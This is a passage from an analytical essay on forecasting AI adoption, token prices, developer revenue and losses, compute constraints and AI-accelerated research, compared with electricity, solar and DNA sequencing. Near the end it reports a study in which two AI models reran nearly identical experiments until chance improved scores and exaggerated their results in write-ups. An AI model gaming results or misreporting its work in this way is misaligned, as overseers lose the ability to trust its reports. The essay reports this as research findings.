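Past technologies also took a long time to spread through firms. Goldschlag cites figures showing that electricity rose from 9% of American manufacturing horsepower in 1909 to 53% in 1929. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that is a growth rate k of about 0.12 a year. The share of workers who used a computer at work rose from 24.6% in 1984 to 49.8% in 1997, a k of about 0.09. The Census figures for AI imply a rate four to six times as high. But a firm can start using AI without rebuilding its factory, so the share of firms that use it may be a poor measure of how far they have reorganised.

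Revenue growth is the main evidence against Kapoor and colleagues' view that organisational change tightly limits the use of AI. Firms and consumers raised their payments to OpenAI tenfold in two years, and to Anthropic even faster, while most firms had barely reorganised. If the limit were tight, revenue should have grown more slowly. Buyers might be paying for experiments that they will later abandon, but this becomes harder to believe as the sums grow.

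The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a small number of heavy users can produce most of the revenue. Ramp's figures show that spending is very uneven. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. That gap would let firms with checkable work, such as programming, adopt AI first. Revenue could then keep growing exponentially for some time while the typical firm changes slowly.

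The growth would slow once the heaviest users had automated what they could, unless other firms followed. Ramp's new measure of spending per employee can be used to track this. The median adopter's $12 per employee a month should rise slowly, even as models improve, if organisations determine how fast spending grows, but should jump after each major release if model capability does.

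## What separates AI from earlier technologies

AI forecasters have far fewer years of data than solar forecasters had, and what they measure changes as the technology improves. The table compares the main tests so far. The last column shows which model came closest to later data that the forecaster had not used.

| Quantity forecast | Years of data | Does the unit stay the same? | Known ceiling? | Most accurate model |
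|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs of 62 products | 10–39 | Mostly | No | Wright's law, narrowly, given true production |
| Solar costs in 2020 | 33 | Yes | No | Long-run exponential and Wright's law, both well ahead of energy models |
| Adoption of 120 technologies | 10 or more | Yes | Only in hindsight | Gompertz or Bertalanffy-Richards, depending on the stage; no naive exponential tested |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.5, plus an older record | Mostly | No | Older long-run exponential |
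| Cost of the record training run | 8 | No | No, though capital is finite | Naive exponential; no S-curve tested |
| Price of AI at fixed capability | 1–3 | Only within one benchmark | No | Naive exponential, narrowly, over one year |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 2 | Uncertain | Roughly, the number of adults online | Logistic with a low ceiling, narrowly |
| American adults using AI | 1 | Yes | 100% | Logistic, level with a straight line |
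| American firms using AI | 1 | No, the survey question changed | 100% | None clearly better over six months |
| AI developers' revenue | 1–2 | Yes | No | Naive exponential; no S-curve tested |

The AI tests cover short periods, the margins between forecasting models are mostly small, and several tests included no serious competing model. Some differences between AI and older technologies make every forecast less certain, and others push forecasts too high or too low.

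### Very short price series

A short record makes forecast errors larger but doesn't bias them in either direction. The random-walk formula from the cost hindcasts, K² × (h + h²/N), gives a rough estimate of how much larger. Du lists prices per million input tokens for four successive OpenAI models, which were $30 for GPT-4 in March 2023, $10 for GPT-4 Turbo that November, $5 for GPT-4o in May 2024 and $2 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. The natural logarithm of the price fell by 2.71 in 25 months, or 1.30 a year, which is a 3.7-fold drop in price each year.

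The yearly noise K measures how far each change strayed from that average.

| Period | Length in years | Change in log price | Change at the average rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to November 2023 | 0.67 | −1.10 | −0.87 | −0.23 |
| November 2023 to May 2024 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.65 | −0.04 |
| May 2024 to April 2025 | 0.92 | −0.92 | −1.19 | +0.28 |

Squaring each difference, dividing it by the length of its period and adding up the results gives 0.167. Dividing that by two, one less than the number of changes, gives K² = 0.084, so K is 0.29. The record is 2.08 years long, so the expected squared error five years ahead is

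0.084 × (5 + 25/2.08) = 1.42

The square root is 1.19, which corresponds to a typical error of a factor of 3.3.

The central forecast for April 2030 is $0.003 per million tokens, with a 90% prediction interval from about $0.0001 to $0.10. The top of that range is a thousand times the bottom, partly because K is estimated from only three changes and the interval includes the uncertainty in that estimate. With thirty years of data and the same noise, the top would be only about eleven times the bottom, so most of the uncertainty comes from the short record.

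Even the thousandfold range is probably too narrow. Du chose these four models as a representative path, and a hand-picked path tends to be smoother than the market. The lowest price of matching GPT-4 on the GPQA Diamond science questions was much more erratic, falling from $37.50 to $0.13 and then to $0.12. The same calculation on those three prices gives a noise level, K, of 2.9 and a typical five-year error of a factor of several hundred thousand, which is useless for planning. For a tenfold yearly fall, Farmer and Lafond's pattern implies a K of about 1.75, which gives a typical five-year error of a factor of roughly 600 with three years of data.

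A very fast fall in cost can slow after a few years, as it did in DNA sequencing. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $7 million in late 2007 to under $8,000 four years later, as new machines replaced an older method. That is about 5.5-fold a year, within the range that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for AI. An exponential fitted to those four years would have put the cost in late 2015 below $10, more than a hundred times lower than the actual cost of over $1,000. People tend to notice a technology, and start forecasting it, while its price is falling fastest, so forecasts based on short series that begin then will often be too low.

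### A product that keeps changing

The product that AI developers sell changes from year to year, whereas a genome is the same product every year. The research group METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need to do them. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports lengths of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. That is a 1,440-fold increase in four years, or about sixfold a year.

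As AI systems take on longer tasks, the same invoices can support a forecast of rising or falling costs, depending on whether the forecaster tracks the price of a run or the price of an hour's worth of work. Suppose a company pays $1 for an AI run that does a 40-minute task, and two years later pays $5 for a run that does a 12-hour task. The price of a run has risen fivefold, but the price of an hour's worth of work has fallen from $1.50 to $0.42.

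Holding a benchmark score constant solves part of the problem, but the measured fall in cost then depends heavily on the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues cite work by Erol and others (2025), who found that the cost of solving a problem fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. Over three years those rates differ by a factor of more than 400. A fixed score also becomes less relevant over time. Even a perfect 2022 forecast of the price of 30-second tasks would not help a company budget for AI in 2026, because the company now buys AI for different tasks.

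As the product changes, the ceilings on hours of use and on firms' spending also rise, so an S-curve fitted to either today will usually underestimate the ceiling. Wagenvoort and colleagues let the ceilings for gas and hydropower grow with energy demand. This is hard to do for AI because nobody knows how much more of the economy's work AI can do when the length of tasks it can complete doubles.

Even before AI, the price of a copy of software was a poor measure of progress, because a word processor from 2020 does far more than one from 1985. Progress in chips was easier to measure because the transistor stayed a comparable unit even as computers changed. Farmer and Lafond's sample includes transistors, memory chips and DNA sequencing but no software, so the hindcasts provide little evidence about products that change as AI does.

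### Prices and costs

Most AI data are prices, not costs, and OpenAI's accounts show how far the two can differ. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025 (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026). Its audited accounts show that it spent $34 billion in 2025, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue (Zitron, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, 2026).

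The total shows that investors paid for much of the progress that made OpenAI's answers cheaper. Because it includes research and training, it doesn't show that OpenAI sold those answers for less than they cost to produce. Some of the costs are also hard to interpret because Microsoft is both a major shareholder in OpenAI and its largest supplier of computing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* calculates that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft.

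Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, although revenue grew by around 50%. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and adds that the loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09, so OpenAI moved closer to covering its costs, but its loss was still larger than its revenue.

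Anthropic's revenue relative to its computing costs changed much faster. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports from the company's stock market prospectus that it earned 67 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing. The table's figures for the other quarters are based on the first-half totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), and Epoch AI's computing cost figures.

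| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2025 | $0.67 |
| First quarter 2026 | $1.40 |
| Second quarter 2026 | $2.07 |
| Third quarter 2026 | $1.70 |

The ratio tripled in six months and then fell by almost a fifth. Computing here includes research as well as serving customers, so the ratio isn't a profit margin on each answer. Still, a forecaster who looked only at list prices would have missed a change this large.

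If competition has been squeezing margins, extrapolating past prices gives forecasts that are too low, because margins can't shrink forever. Competition has increased. Du estimates that OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% in three years. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1, and in early 2025 DeepSeek launched its rival R1 at $0.55. Du concludes that o1's higher price reflected market power, since nobody could profitably sell at $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. This is plausible but doesn't quite follow. DeepSeek may have sold R1 at a loss, and R1 is unusually cheap to run because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

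The effect of ending subsidies depends on how fast prices are falling. Suppose OpenAI had to raise its prices 2.6-fold to cover all its 2025 spending, and customers still bought the same amount. If prices were otherwise falling tenfold a year, they would return to the old level in five months. At the 1.7-fold yearly fall that Zhu measured for typical tokens, it would take nearly two years. Subsidies are therefore a small problem for forecasting the price of the newest abilities and a larger one for forecasting an average bill.

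Earlier technologies had this problem in a milder form. In the 1980s, for example, American chip makers accused Japanese rivals of selling memory chips below cost. AI is unusual because its leading sellers have lost more than they earned while their main product became many times cheaper.

### Chips, power and capital

Most software costs almost nothing to copy, so its makers can supply any number of customers. Each answer from an AI model uses chips and electricity, so in this respect AI is more like a utility. Limits on chips and electricity make exponential forecasts of use too high, and can make price forecasts too low because buyers bid up scarce capacity.

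Investment in AI infrastructure is close to $1 trillion a year, according to the Epoch AI figures in the section on training costs. The computing power of the world's AI chips grows 2.6-fold a year, and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. To keep up that growth, spending has to rise about 1.7-fold a year (2.6 / 1.49). It would reach about $5 trillion after three years and $16 trillion after five, which is more than an eighth of the world's current economic output of about $120 trillion a year. Growth in computing power will almost certainly slow before then. If spending stopped growing, the computing power that companies buy each year would still rise, but only 1.49-fold.

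Power limits growth sooner, but it also makes the next two years easier to forecast. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so forecasters can count the sites now under construction to get a rough upper bound on capacity in 2028. This count is better information than any curve fitted to past use, and forecasters of solar panels or telephones seldom had anything as direct.

Long contracts make the effect of capital harder to predict. Tully reports that Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion and can't cancel 70% of them by value, about $441 billion. Mowshowitz puts its total commitments at roughly $800 billion. The $441 billion equals more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic's $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, plus the roughly $100 billion it expected to raise from its listing, would cover about half of that.

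If demand keeps growing fast, these contracts will look cheap and Anthropic will have to buy extra computing at high short-term prices, as it did in the third quarter. If demand disappoints, it will have paid for capacity that it can fill only by cutting prices. The first outcome would push prices above their trend, and the second would push them below it. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to stronger rival models and problems with Anthropic's own, not to a shortage of chips, so the slowdown isn't good evidence that supply limited growth.

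Memory chips are the closest precedent. Their makers also commit to factories years ahead, and the industry has swung between shortage and glut for decades. In Farmer and Lafond's data, DRAM was harder to forecast than transistors, with a typical ten-year error of a factor of 8, compared with 3.7 for transistors. The cost of DRAM still fell enormously over the long run. Supply cycles are therefore a reason to widen the forecast intervals for AI costs, but they don't give us reason to expect the decline to stop.

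### AI that speeds up AI research

All the models in the earlier sections assume that the rate of progress stays constant or slows down. If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, progress could accelerate, and even the naive exponential would underestimate it.

The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks to estimate how fast its models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR found that Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

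Three things weaken the estimate. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4-fold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning in full. The estimate also rests on only about a year of data, the same length as the price series above.

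The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, used these figures five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is roughly 1 plus 80% of METR's 0.9 increase. They all now expect an AI system that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and one gives the end of 2027 even if progress never speeds up beyond its recent pace.

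The group's forecasts have been first too fast and then too slow. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August 2026, their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that they inferred three months later. These errors are a reason for wide intervals, but they don't show that the latest update is wrong.

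Epoch AI tested whether AI can do research alone by giving two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was a recent human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 made no improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and both exaggerated their results in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better but still fell short. Owen and Bye concluded that AI is far from automating AI research, but they also called progress exceptionally fast.

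*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies and explains why agents do better on other tests. Most benchmarks of research ability use narrow tasks with easily checked results, and agents have become good at these.

These findings are compatible with METR's, because a model that can't invent a method alone can still write code, run experiments and save researchers a lot of time. The Epoch AI test is therefore weak evidence on whether AI has already sped up research. It is stronger evidence against the forecast for 2027, which requires AI to invent methods alone, something it failed to do in October. The test covered only one technique, though, and the models have changed since.

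If AI speeds up AI research, prices could fall much faster than past rates suggest. Suppose better algorithms used to cut the price of a given ability threefold a year, and research now runs 1.7 times as fast. The price would then fall 6.5-fold a year (3^1.7), and after three years a forecast based on the old rate would be about ten times too high. If AI actually speeds up research 1.3-fold, which is closer to METR's figure for all developers, the forecast would be about three times too high. This calculation assumes that efficiency improves in step with benchmark scores, which METR didn't measure.

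A speed-up that kept growing would have a much larger effect. If the pace of research rose 1.7-fold every year, the forecast based on the old rate would be over a thousand times too high after three years. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that simply extrapolating compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. That outcome depends on whether researchers can keep finding improvements as easily and get enough chips for their experiments. The supply of chips grows only 2.6-fold a year, which limits how many experiments AI agents can run.

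Chips offer a partial precedent for this feedback. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, but the cost of a transistor fell at a fairly steady rate instead of faster and faster, because each generation took more research effort than the last. The same could happen with AI. But design software only helped human engineers, while AI may eventually do the research itself, which no technology in the hindcasts has done.
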